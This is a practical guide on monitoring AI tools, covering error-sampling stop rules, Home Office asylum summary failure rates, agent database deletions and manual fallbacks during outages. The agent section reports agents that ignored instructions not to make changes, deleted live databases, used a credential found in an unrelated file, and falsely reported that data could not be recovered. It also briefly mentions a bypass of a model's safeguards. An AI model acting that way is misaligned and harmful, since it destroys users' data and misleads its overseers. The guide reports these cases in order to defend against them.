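The futility boundary is the minimum acceptable performance, and the researchers compare it with the measured result. The non-inferiority margin is their fixed target, which they compare with the favourable end of the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well). In medical trials, "non-inferiority margin" usually means the largest acceptable shortfall against an existing treatment instead. For screening and data extraction, crossing either limit is enough to stop.

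A tool can score above the futility boundary and still be dropped if its interval ends below 95%. A tool that keeps 18 of 20 relevant studies scores 90%, well above the boundary. With so few studies, the interval reaches up to about 97%, so the tool may still be good enough and stays in. If it keeps 180 of 200, the score is again 90%, but the interval ends at about 93%. The researchers then have enough evidence that the tool will not reach 95%, and they drop it.

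The published table's heading gives the upper end of the interval for every measure, but for an error rate the optimistic end is the lower one. Read literally, the rule would stop a tool that had made no major errors in 100 checks, because the upper limit would still be about 3%. Flemyng's explanation refers to the most optimistic estimate, so the researchers probably mean the lower end. An organisation that copies the table should state in words which end it uses for error rates.

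The screening limits are much stricter about missed studies than about irrelevant ones. A reviewer can throw out an irrelevant paper after a few minutes' reading, but may never learn of a relevant one that the tool rejected. The housing charity has the same reason to set a lower limit for urgent requests marked routine than for routine requests marked urgent.

CESAR also sets a separate limit for usability. Flemyng suggests that a tool may not be worth using if it still makes the work harder after the standard training and lacks adequate support. This is a simple way to handle complaints that a tool "gets in the way", which the charity does not count as errors.

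The numbers come partly from a Cochrane-led community survey of what people expect from evidence reviews that use AI, and partly from existing guidance and expert advice. Slides on CESAR from the National Academies, the US scientific academies, also cite an earlier study of data extraction and published norms for usability scores. The slides give the sensitivity limits for data extraction as 90% and 98% instead of 92% and 97%, so the team has used slightly different numbers at different times. Flemyng acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of "good enough".

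Users asked how many errors they would accept may demand more of a machine than they manage themselves. CESAR can check this because it has a comparison group without AI. A small organisation can ask its staff the question, then have two of them separately sort the same 100 old requests and count how often they disagree. If experienced staff disagree about four requests in 100, a 1% error limit for the tool makes little sense.

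### What a sample without errors supports

A tool may still have a considerable error rate even if an organisation finds no errors in its first checks. By the rule of three, used earlier for the eating disorder chatbot, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n after n random checks with no errors.

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random outputs are all correct is (1 − p)^n. At an error rate of 1%, 300 checks would all come out clean about 4.9% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), and at a higher rate this would happen less often. So 300 checks without an error support the claim that the error rate is under 1%, while 100 support only "under 3%" and 50 only "under 6%".

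With one error in n checks, the upper limit on the error rate is about 4.7/n, so the organisation needs around 475 checks to support "under 1%". With two errors, it needs around 630. It should decide on the number of checks beforehand, because someone who stops checking as soon as the result looks good will overstate the tool's accuracy.

At 50 checks a week, the charity would need six weeks without an error to claim an error rate under 1%. Six weeks is reasonable for a silent trial, but the charity needs an answer sooner once the tool is in use. At that point it only needs to know whether the tool has become clearly worse than it was, which is easier to establish.

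### Fifty checks a week

The charity's tool sorts about 1,000 requests in a five-day week. A member of staff checks 50 of them, picked at random, and the charity stops the tool if four or more labels are wrong. At two minutes a request, the check takes an hour and 40 minutes.

Even a tool with a steady error rate will produce a bad sample now and then. The binomial formula gives the chance of finding exactly k errors in 50 checks when the true rate is p:

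C(50, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(50 − k)

C(50, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the 50 labels are wrong. There is one way to have no errors, 50 ways to have one, 1,225 to have two and 19,600 to have three. At a true rate of 2%, the chance of exactly two errors is 1,225 × 0.02² × 0.98^48, or 18.6%. The full set of results is:

| Errors found in 50 checks | If the true rate is 2% | If the true rate is 9% |
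|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 37.2% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 18.6% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 17.0% |
| 4 or more (stop) | 1.8% | 67.0% |

If the error rate stayed at 2%, the charity would still stop the tool in 1.8% of weeks, or about once a year. If the error rate rose to 9%, the charity would have a 67% chance of stopping the tool in the first week. The chance of missing the problem two weeks running is 0.33 × 0.33, or 11%, so the charity would stop the tool within two weeks 89% of the time. The spreadsheet formula =1-BINOM.DIST(3,50,0.02,TRUE) gives the 1.8%, and changing 0.02 to 0.09 gives the 67%.

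Changing either number has a price:

| Checks a week | Stop at | Stops by chance at 2% | Stops in the first week at 9% | Stops within two weeks at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 errors | 1.3% of weeks | 39% | 63% |
| 50 | 3 errors | 7.8% | 84% | 97% |
| 50 | 4 errors | 1.8% | 67% | 89% |
| 50 | 5 errors | 0.3% | 47% | 72% |
| 100 | 6 errors | 1.5% | 90% | 99% |

With a limit of three errors, the charity finds a bad tool sooner but also stops a good one about four times a year. Checking 100 requests takes another 100 minutes but improves both figures, provided the limit rises too. If the charity doubled its checks and still stopped at four errors, it would stop a tool with a 2% error rate in 14% of weeks.

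The weekly rule is slow to catch small changes. If the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the charity has only a 14% chance of stopping each week, and would take seven weeks on average to stop. It should also add up the results every 12 weeks. In 600 checks it would expect about 12 errors at 2% and 24 at 4%, a difference that is much easier to detect.

Staff can use the same sample size to check a suspicious day. Suppose the tool labels 15 messages urgent instead of the usual 30. If it missed 15 urgent requests, they would be in the routine queue and make up about 8% of its 185 messages. A random sample of 50 from that queue would almost certainly include at least one of them. If all 50 are routine, the weather is a better explanation for the drop than a fault in the tool.

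### What makes a check valid

The calculations assume that every output had the same chance of selection. Staff who choose the requests themselves will pick short ones, interesting ones or those they already doubt. The first 50 on a Monday are also unrepresentative, because weekend messages differ from the rest. The charity should number the week's requests and use a spreadsheet to draw 50 at random. Someone other than the supplier should do this, and staff should not know which requests are in the sample until they have handled them.

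The checker compares each label with the tenant's full message, not just the tool's one-line summary. If the summary leaves out the smell of gas, the label "routine" will look correct. She should also sort the request herself before she sees the tool's label. When the tool writes summaries, she can't check them completely blind, but she can read the source first, note the five most important facts, and then look for them in the summary.

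A written definition of error prevents arguments after the result is known. The CESAR slides from the National Academies grade differences by their consequences, and class as "inconsequential" those that would probably not affect anyone's conclusions. The charity might write that a label is wrong if it would delay a repair beyond the time promised to tenants. It should also record cases where the message is too vague to judge.

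Checkers make mistakes too. If a checker wrongly marks one in 50 correct labels as errors, the tool's apparent error rate rises from 2% to about 4%, and the charity will stop it unnecessarily in one week out of seven. A second person should confirm each apparent error before it counts. They should also recheck a few of the labels that the first checker accepted, because otherwise the correction could only lower the apparent error rate.

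Staff should count grave errors separately. In the example from the section on facial recognition, the tool missed two gas leaks among 4,000 requests. A weekly sample of 50 would contain such an error about once in 40 weeks, so a clean sample is almost no evidence that the tool catches gas leaks. Staff should also read every message that mentions gas, whatever its label. If these include ten reported leaks a week, six weeks without a miss would support the claim that the tool misses fewer than one reported leak in 20, but staff should still stop the tool if it misses even one. The random sample is still useful because a search for the word "gas" will not find a message from a tenant who describes a smell of rotten eggs.

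A tool with an acceptable overall error rate can also serve one group of people badly. If one request in 20 is in a language other than English, and the tool gets 20% of those wrong but only 1% of the others, the overall error rate is still about 2%. The weekly sample would include two or three of these requests, too few to reveal the problem. A separate sample of 20 requests in other languages would contain four errors on average. The charity can take these separate samples in rotation, checking requests in other languages one week and requests from sheltered housing the next.

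### The Home Office's asylum summaries

A caseworker deciding an asylum claim has to read the interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool writes a short summary of it. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, the tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud service. The Home Office can change how it uses the model but cannot inspect the model's workings.

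Staff tried the tool in two eight-week phases in 2024. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares 334 cases handled with summaries and 95 without. Caseworkers with a summary took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review a transcript. A check of some of the decisions found similar quality in both groups. The evaluation warns that the pilots were small, the offices may not be typical, staff reported their own times, and there were too few cases to test fully for differences between groups of claimants. It recommends continuous monitoring in any wider use.

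Specialists read every summary in the pilot before a caseworker saw it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases without a summary. The findings on time and quality therefore describe the tool with its worst summaries already removed. Even then, 23% of the users surveyed were not fully confident in the summaries, though only 26 people answered the survey.

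The summary tool went into general use on 27 April 2026. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament dated the next day, Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, said that a second tool, which searches policy documents about claimants' home countries, already had a dedicated inbox and specialist tests (Norris, 2026). For the summaries, he wrote, "the same approach to ongoing evaluation and feedback mechanisms is being set out". By his account, the Home Office began using the summaries in real cases before it had finished arranging how to monitor them.

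Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, spent six months obtaining more information through members of Parliament and freedom of information requests. It campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions and wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, so readers should treat its conclusions as those of one side. The error counts, however, come from the Home Office's own replies:

| | Pilot, 2024 | General use, April to July 2026 |
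|---|---|---|
| Summaries that specialists checked | All of them, before use | 203, or about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 |
| What counted as a failure | Inaccurate or missing information | "Not useful" for getting to know the case, or a score of 2 or below for consistency |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at the first review, 15% after the second |

Illingworth's (2026) *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* reports that 139 of the 203 summaries passed and 45 failed. Specialists may have flagged the other 19 for a closer look. Summaries that fail or are flagged go to a second review, where 30 of the 56 that specialists examined failed again. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the group's figure of 15%, which is 30 of the 203. The group says the exact procedure is unclear.

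### What 203 checks can support

A sample's precision depends mainly on the number of checks and hardly at all on their share of the total, so a 0.3% sample can still give a useful estimate. If the specialists chose summaries at random, 45 failures in 203 imply a true failure rate between 17% and 28%, with 95% confidence. Counting only the 30 that failed twice gives a range of 11% to 20%. Checking 203 summaries out of 2,000 would have given nearly the same ranges.

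The 0.3% is a rough estimate that assumes the Home Office handled 17,515 cases a month for four months and produced a summary for each. The tool went live only at the end of April, so three months would be closer, which would raise the estimate to about 0.4%. The Home Office has not disclosed the number of summaries.

The missing information about selection matters more. If specialists mainly checked summaries that seemed suspicious, the measured failure rate would be too high. If they chose short and simple interviews, it would be too low. The comparison with the pilot is also imperfect because the two sets of specialists used different definitions. Still, both figures for general use are above 9%. If the true rate were still 9%, a random sample of 203 would contain 30 or more failures less than 1% of the time.

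The new definition may well make the tool look better than the old one did. One of the marking form's five criteria, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot fail a summary by itself. A specialist might still call a summary with a serious gap "not useful", so the form probably catches some omissions. But if a claimant said that the police had tortured her and the summary mentions only that they arrested her, every sentence in it may be consistent with the transcript.

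Other people are unlikely to catch such a gap. The claimant can correct the interview record but never sees the summary, and the Home Office does not specifically tell her that it used AI. During the pilot, the summaries did not show where in the transcript their information came from, so checking one meant searching through the interview. The inbox for caseworkers' reports received seven messages in four months. That low number is no sign that the tool works well, because at a failure rate of 15%, even 10,000 summaries would have included 1,500 unfit ones.

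The sample of 203 checks is too small to compare nationalities or languages, or to find rare but serious errors. A group that makes up 5% of claimants would contribute about ten summaries. The evaluation had called for monitoring of both accuracy and effects on different groups.

### Whether the figures should stop the tool

Neither the pilot evaluation nor Norris's answer sets a failure rate at which the Home Office would stop using the summaries. The housing charity's rule of four errors in 50 checks would almost certainly have made the Home Office stop. A tool with a 15% failure rate would reach four errors in 95% of weeks, and one with a 22% rate in nearly every week. A rule based on the pilot, such as suspending the tool if its failure rate is clearly above 9%, would have had the same result.

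CESAR's 3% limit for major errors can't be fairly compared with the Home Office figure, though it looks far stricter. Cochrane counts errors in extracted data, whereas the Home Office marks a whole summary of a long interview. A summary has many more chances to go wrong, and it can fail without containing a major error.

Ministers defend the tool by pointing to the caseworkers who use it. Norris told Parliament that the tool cannot decide a claim and that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they do. Regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that a Home Office spokesperson repeated the argument in October 2026 and added that the department regularly monitors the tools and will publish updated evaluations. A caseworker who reads the whole transcript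 may well notice if the summary is wrong.

Illingworth objects that the pilot's 23-minute saving was in time spent reading transcripts, so caseworkers save time only to the extent that they read the summary instead of the transcript. The objection is strong but slightly overstated, because pilot users described the summary as a refresher, and a caseworker returning to a case after several weeks could save time by skipping only what she had already read. But a caseworker who reads a third faster because she trusts the summary is less likely to find its mistakes. The Home Office could test this by planting a few faulty summaries in training cases.

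The Home Office could also go back to checking every summary, but that would probably take more time than the tool saves. If 23 minutes is 32% of the usual time, reviewing a transcript without a summary takes about 72 minutes. A specialist who compares a summary with the full transcript needs roughly as long, which is about three times what the caseworker saves. Checking a sample takes much less time. The 203 checks took around 240 hours at 72 minutes each, while the pilot's saving would come to nearly 27,000 hours across 70,000 cases. Even if the real saving is a fraction of that, the Home Office could do several times as many checks and still save time.

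The time saving may not have appeared at all. Open Rights Group calculates, according to the Electronic Immigration Network, that monthly initial asylum decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Staffing, policy and the mix of claims also affect these figures, so they do not show that the tool slowed anyone down. But they do mean that the Home Office cannot assume the pilot's 23-minute saving when it weighs the tool's benefit against its errors.

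The policy search tool has no comparable error rate. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris, confirmed in August 2026 that the Home Office had stopped testing it. A stop rule based on samples cannot work for that tool until testing resumes. Outside pressure may lead the Home Office to resume it. The borders inspector, a public watchdog, has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its inspections for the coming year, but has not confirmed that it will inspect the tools.

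Under a workable rule for the summaries, the Home Office would check 200 at random each month and count serious omissions as failures. In the pilot, specialists judged 9% of summaries unfit for use. If the Home Office accepted that rate, which would be lenient, it could suspend the tool when a month's checks found 27 failures. A tool with a 9% failure rate would reach that number by chance in about 2% of months, and one with a 15% rate would reach it in about 75%. The Home Office would also immediately review similar cases if any summary left out a claimant's main reason for fearing persecution.

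The manual fallback is simple, because caseworkers would read transcripts without a summary, as they did until April 2026. At the pilot's rate, this would add about 38 hours of work per 100 cases, but it would also spare caseworkers an estimated 15 to 22 unfit summaries, based on the sample. Before switching the tool back on, the Home Office could require a fresh random sample of 200 with fewer than 18 failures, and a second look at any refused claim whose summary had failed.

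## An AI agent that deleted a company's database: limits set before use

Checking a sample of a tool's outputs finds errors after the tool has made them, which is soon enough if staff can still correct a label or a summary. An AI agent carries out tasks itself, such as sending messages, paying invoices or deleting records, so its mistakes can do their full damage before anyone reads an output. In July 2025, an agent from the US company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who had told it to stop making changes. In April 2026, another agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds.

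### Advice and action

An AI agent's actions change a system, whereas people can review or discard text before they use it. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed framework for assessing agents, gives the example of a $75,000 payment. An agent may prepare the payment, but the instruction must not reach the bank until the right people have approved it.

The housing charity's current tool only sorts requests. Suppose the supplier offers a version that also orders repairs, texts tenants and closes duplicate requests. Staff could reopen a request it closed by mistake or cancel an unnecessary repair, perhaps for a fee. But they could not take back a text that gave one tenant's address to another. Before using the agent, the charity should go through every action the agent could take and mark those that staff cannot undo, because reporting a concern afterwards will not help with them.

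### The deletion and the false report about recovery

Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He was trying out "vibe coding", where a user describes an app in ordinary language and an AI agent builds it. He enjoyed it at first, but on 18 July he complained that the agent was hiding faults behind invented data and reports, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). The same day he posted that it had deleted his database during a "code freeze", a declared halt to all changes. He had instructed it to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

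SaaStr reported losing 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, and counted eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent could reach the records because the app used a single database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin's team had not realised.

80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reports that the agent's first message said only that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared it. The agent later wrote that it had run a database command without permission. It also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data because a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) was impossible and it had destroyed every version.

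This was false, and on 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks that included database changes, so he could have checked. SaaStr explains that the agent had no access to this documentation. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim instead of relying on it.

In SaaStr's *We've Now Shipped 3 Vibe Coded Apps to Production*, he admits he had no fallback plan or manual backups. He recovered his records with a function he had never tested. No customers depended on the app because it had not launched, and it still had not launched at the time of that later account.

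### What Replit changed

On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion "unacceptable". He said the company had started to separate test databases from live ones automatically and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, and pointed to a one-click restore from backups. According to SaaStr, Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation.

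Separating the test database from the live one does the most to prevent another deletion. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. Changes to the structure of the test database reach the live one when the user publishes the app. Before applying them, Replit flags any change that could remove data and asks for approval.

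Users can still lose data by approving changes carelessly. If a user renames a column and does not confirm the rename when asked, Replit deletes the column's data. Some apps also use an outside database, and users should find out whether the agent can write to it.

### Why a typed instruction does not stop an agent

A user's instruction to "make no changes" becomes part of the text from which the model generates its next action. It makes a change less likely but doesn't block it. A permission can block a change because a separate system enforces it. If the agent's login has no right to delete records, the database rejects any delete command, whatever instructions the agent has received.

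Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July. Seconds after he posted that nobody could enforce one in apps like Replit, the agent broke it again. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode alone solves this, since a freeze has to hold while the agent can make changes. Planning modes can also fail. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reports that a member of the team behind Cursor, a rival coding tool, acknowledged a critical bug in how its planning mode enforced restrictions. A user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands.

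An agent's apology is also weak evidence of what happened. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" and destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had first tried Replit that month. It generated this explanation when he asked for one, as it had generated the false report about recovery. An organisation should check the database and the system's log of commands instead.

Five kinds of limit can restrict an agent regardless of what it generates:

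- **Permissions.** The agent gets its own login, which lets it do only what its task requires. The charity can withdraw the login at any time.
- **A separate test copy.** Staff and the supplier try out changes on invented records, using a login that does not open the live system.
- **Approval.** The software holds an irreversible action until a named person releases it.
- **Spending and volume limits.** The charity might let the agent close 20 requests and order £500 of repairs a day. In three and a half days Lemkin ran up $607.70 in charges on top of a $25 monthly plan, or about $174 a day. A $100 limit would have stopped the agent on the first day.
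- **Backups out of reach.** The charity keeps copies in a separate account, and never stores the password where the agent could find it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's database on 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. Crane describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

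The agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed deletions. A single request deleted the live database and the backups stored in the same volume. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, faster than most escalation pathways would allow, but the data was already gone.

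PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy. When drivers arrived to collect cars on the Saturday, the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account, Abdelwahab writes that the company later recovered all the data and that it keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer. But in *Accidental prisma migrate reset on production DB*, a support thread, Railway's automated assistant told another customer that the company held no hidden copies and could not recover his data. That customer had overwritten a database instead of deleting a volume, and the assistant may have been wrong. Even so, a small business should not count on its data being recovered as PocketOS's was.

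The same five limits would have helped to different degrees in the two cases:

| Limit | Would it have prevented the Replit deletion? | Would it have prevented the PocketOS deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Yes, if the agent could not write to live data | Yes, if every token it could find had been restricted |
| Separate test copy | Yes, with a separate login | Not alone; PocketOS had one, but the token also opened the live system |
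| Approval | Probably, if the software had held the command | Only if the approver had realised that the volume held live data |
| Spending and volume limits | No, unless they covered deletions | No, unless they covered deletions |
| Backups out of reach | No, but recovery would not have depended on the rollback | No, but a daily copy would have reduced the loss to about a day |

Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's permissions. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make that option obvious. A customer without engineers may overlook the option and be little safer than if it did not exist.

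A delay would have prevented the harm without anyone predicting the mistake. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours, during which customers could cancel them, but the direct route that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route. Had it been in place earlier, Crane could have cancelled the deletion ten minutes later.

The age of the backup matters just as much to the housing charity. If it had to restore a backup from three months ago, it would lose about 13,000 repair requests, compared with at most 200 if it made a backup every night.

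### Questions for a supplier

A manager can ask about all of this without knowing how an agent works:

1. What can the agent send, buy, change or delete in our live system?
2. Which logins and tokens can it use or find, and what does each one allow?
3. If it tries something we have forbidden, which other system blocks it?
4. Which of its actions can we not undo, and who has to approve them?
5. How much can it spend, and how many records can it change, before it has to stop?
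6. How old is the newest backup, and could somebody with the agent's login delete it?
7. Which of our own staff can cut off its access on a Saturday evening without calling you?

"We have instructed it never to do that" is not a good answer to any of them. Nor is a setting for the agent's independence, unless it also changes the agent's permissions. The release notes in Replit's *September 19, 2025* (2025) offer four such levels, which determine how much the agent plans and reviews. A manager would still have to ask what it can delete at the lowest one. (The charity can put the answers into its contract, which a later section covers.)

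### Two demonstrations to ask for

In the first demonstration, the charity revokes the agent's access during a task. The supplier tells the agent to change the telephone numbers of 50 invented tenants, one at a time. After about ten changes, the person at the charity with authority to stop the agent uses her own computer to revoke its access. She notes how many more records change and how long that takes. The supplier then tries to start the task again, and the system should refuse.

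She should also ask the supplier to try deleting an invented record with the agent's login, without going through the agent. If the system blocks the deletion, she knows that the login cannot delete that record, whereas a refusal from the agent would only show her how it responded once.

This demonstration does not prove that the agent has no other way in. At PocketOS, withdrawing the login the agent had been given would not have disabled a token in an unrelated file. The supplier should therefore list every credential within the agent's reach and revoke them all. Revoking access does not undo completed actions, and nobody could have revoked it within nine seconds. It limits the damage much better when an agent makes many small mistakes, such as closing requests one by one, than when it deletes everything at once.

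In the second demonstration, the supplier restores the previous day's records while the charity watches. The day before, a member of staff notes the total number of requests and prints 50 chosen at random. The supplier restores the backup as a second copy, and she compares it with her notes and printouts and records how long the restore took. Railway's documentation describes this kind of restore, which leaves the original database running. Restoring over the live system is riskier, and on Railway it also removes any newer backups, according to the company's guide to backups.

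If all 50 requests match, up to 6% of the records could still be wrong, by the rule of three. The test covers only what is in the backup, and the backup may leave out tenants' photographs or the agent's settings. It also doesn't show that the backup would survive if someone deleted the whole account, so the supplier should restore from the copy in the separate account. Even a perfect restore brings back yesterday's records, not today's, and staff have to serve tenants by hand until it finishes. The charity should repeat both demonstrations at least once a year and after any major change to the tool.

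### What approvals cost

If the charity's agent takes 200 actions a day and an employee spends 30 seconds approving each, approvals take an hour and 40 minutes. The earlier evidence on human checks suggests she would soon approve them without reading. If the agent needs approval only for the ten actions that staff cannot undo, she can spend two minutes on each and finish in 20 minutes.

Approvals also cause delays. An agent that needs permission at 8 pm has to wait until morning unless somebody is on duty, and staff may switch approvals off to avoid the wait. According to The Daily WTF, an agent using another company's tools needs approval for every action by default, unless users exempt the tool. The Daily WTF also claims that the PocketOS team turned such protections off. Crane's account does not mention whether they did.

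The approver needs enough information to know when to refuse. The PocketOS request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so a tired engineer could easily have approved it. The charity should ask for a message in plain words, such as "Delete 1,206 live tenant records; you cannot undo this", with the count taken from the database, not the agent.

Sure suggests requiring two people's approval for some actions and never delegating others to an agent. At the charity, deleting tenants' records belongs in the second group, because staff rarely need to do it and can do it themselves in a few minutes.

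## Hospital outages and withdrawn AI models: whether the manual fallback works

A supplier may have to withdraw a tool that works well and its customers want to keep. Staff then have to do the work by hand from that day, as they would while a supplier restores a deleted database. Little research covers organisations that lose an AI tool in this way, but hospitals have recorded what happens when their computers fail.

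### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time (10:21 pm in Britain), according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day. Many offices in Britain would therefore have found out on Monday morning.

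Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the model was withdrawn. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same weaknesses, but it had to comply with the government's controls at once. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a "fragile truce".

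The order probably did limited practical damage. Anthropic had released the models only three days earlier, so few organisations can have come to depend on them, and its older models kept running. A similar order against a model that thousands of companies had built into their products would do far more harm.

Fable 5 also came back slightly different. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to an older model. Subscribers could at first use Fable 5 for only half of their weekly allowance. A deployer should therefore test a tool again after a suspension, even if nobody found a fault in it.

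The housing charity may depend on such a model without knowing it, because suppliers often build their tools on another company's AI. If that model disappeared, the supplier might switch to a different one overnight, which could change the labels. The charity should ask which model the tool uses and what would replace it. It should ask any backup supplier the same questions, since Shelby warns that services relying on the same provider can fail together.

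Suppliers also routinely retire old models, usually announcing the date in advance. This gives the charity time to run the replacement silently beside the old tool and compare their labels. The charity needs a manual fallback for when a model is withdrawn without warning.

### What hospitals lost in July 2024

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and technicians had to repair each machine in person. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on US hospitals from outside. The researchers had already been scanning hospitals' internet-connected systems every few hours to detect cyberattacks, so they could compare that day with the two weeks before and after.

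Of 2,232 hospitals with usable data, 759 (34%) had disruptions. The researchers examined 1,098 affected services and judged that 239 directly concerned patients, such as systems for viewing scans, health records and fetal monitors. More than half of the 1,098 were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. Where the researchers could measure recovery by scanning internet addresses, 58% of the disruptions ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than 48 hours.

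These figures measure how many systems stopped responding, but not how many patients came to harm. A hospital whose record system could not be reached from the internet may still have been able to use it internally. The method also missed many systems behind firewalls or in the cloud.

A fallback that works for an afternoon would have been enough for most of these disruptions, but other outages last far longer. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the same incident, reports that when a successful cyberattack forces a hospital to work without its systems, the outage lasts more than 24 days on average. An organisation cannot know when an outage begins how long it will last.

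### Instructions that staff did not follow

Most hospitals have written procedures for working without computers, but staff do not always carry them out. Davis describes a three-year study of a large hospital system in the eastern United States in *Patient safety jeopardized by EHR downtime, JAMIA says*. The researchers searched 80,381 reports of safety problems and found 76 that explicitly involved an outage of the electronic health record, including some outages for planned maintenance. About half of the 76 concerned laboratory tests. In 46%, staff had not followed the procedures or the hospital had none. Only 28% of the reports showed that staff had carried out the procedures successfully.

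Staff file such reports when something goes wrong, so the study has little data on outages that passed without trouble and none on problems that nobody reported. Still, if the written plans were the main weakness, more of the reports would describe staff following a plan that failed.

*Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime (2019)* drew on paper records from two hospitals and interviews with 17 employees. Laboratory results took 62% longer on average during outages, and the interviewees often blamed mistakes in carrying out the procedure or filling in the forms. The exact delay is uncertain because the paper records were incomplete. Slides by Ratwani, a researcher on human factors in healthcare, give an average delay of 20 minutes per test, ranging from 8 to 36.

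The effects of an outage can reach patients in other departments. A study cited in *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* found that patients who had surgery during an outage spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in hospital afterwards.

### Paper, copies, runners and re-entry

Hospitals usually combine four substitutes, and the charity can use a simple version of each:

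| Substitute | How it works | Where it fails | At the charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper forms | Staff write down orders and results on forms prepared in advance | They leave fields blank or mix up two patients | A one-page form with the tenant's name, address, telephone number, problem and time of contact |
| Read-only copy | Staff look up records on a separate computer but cannot change them | The copy lacks everything since its last update | A nightly list of tenants and open repairs |
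| Runners | People carry samples, forms and results between departments | They are needed elsewhere, and papers go missing | An employee who telephones urgent repairs to the contractor |
| Re-entry | Staff type the paper records into the system afterwards | They make copying errors or overlook a form | Two people, one who types and one who checks |

ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a checklist from the US government's health technology office, recommends paper forms and rules for identifying patients correctly. It also advises hospitals to have a way of communicating during an outage that does not depend on the failed system. The outage instructions need to be available without that system too. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, many hospitals in New York and New Jersey could not open their outage procedures because they had them only in electronic form. The charity should print its procedure,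 its telephone list and a stack of forms, and keep them at the front desk.

Staff can introduce errors when they re-enter records after an outage. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* covers a breakdown in which two emergency departments recorded patients on paper and a third used a spreadsheet. Workload rose substantially, and the study warns that staff may have made mistakes when copying the data into the main system. At the charity, a wrong house number would send a plumber to the wrong address, and if nobody marks a request as finished, the contractor may go twice.

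### Three weeks of blood tests by hand

In 2016 a large English hospital lost its electronic system for blood and other laboratory tests for three weeks. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues interviewed 16 of its staff and board members two to five months later for *What are the implications for patient safety and experience* (2021). The laboratory normally processed about 2,000 samples a day and could not keep up on paper. Laboratories had relied on computers for 30 years, and the work was so specialised that managers struggled to find extra staff.

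The hospital responded by telling doctors to send only urgent tests, giving priority to departments such as emergency care, and cancelling operations that might need a blood transfusion unless the patient's life was at risk. Even so, patients in one unit waited six to eight hours for results that normally took up to two. The unit stopped accepting patients from family doctors at 4 pm because their results would not arrive in time. Nurses told patients about the delay when they arrived and let some wait at home for a phone call.

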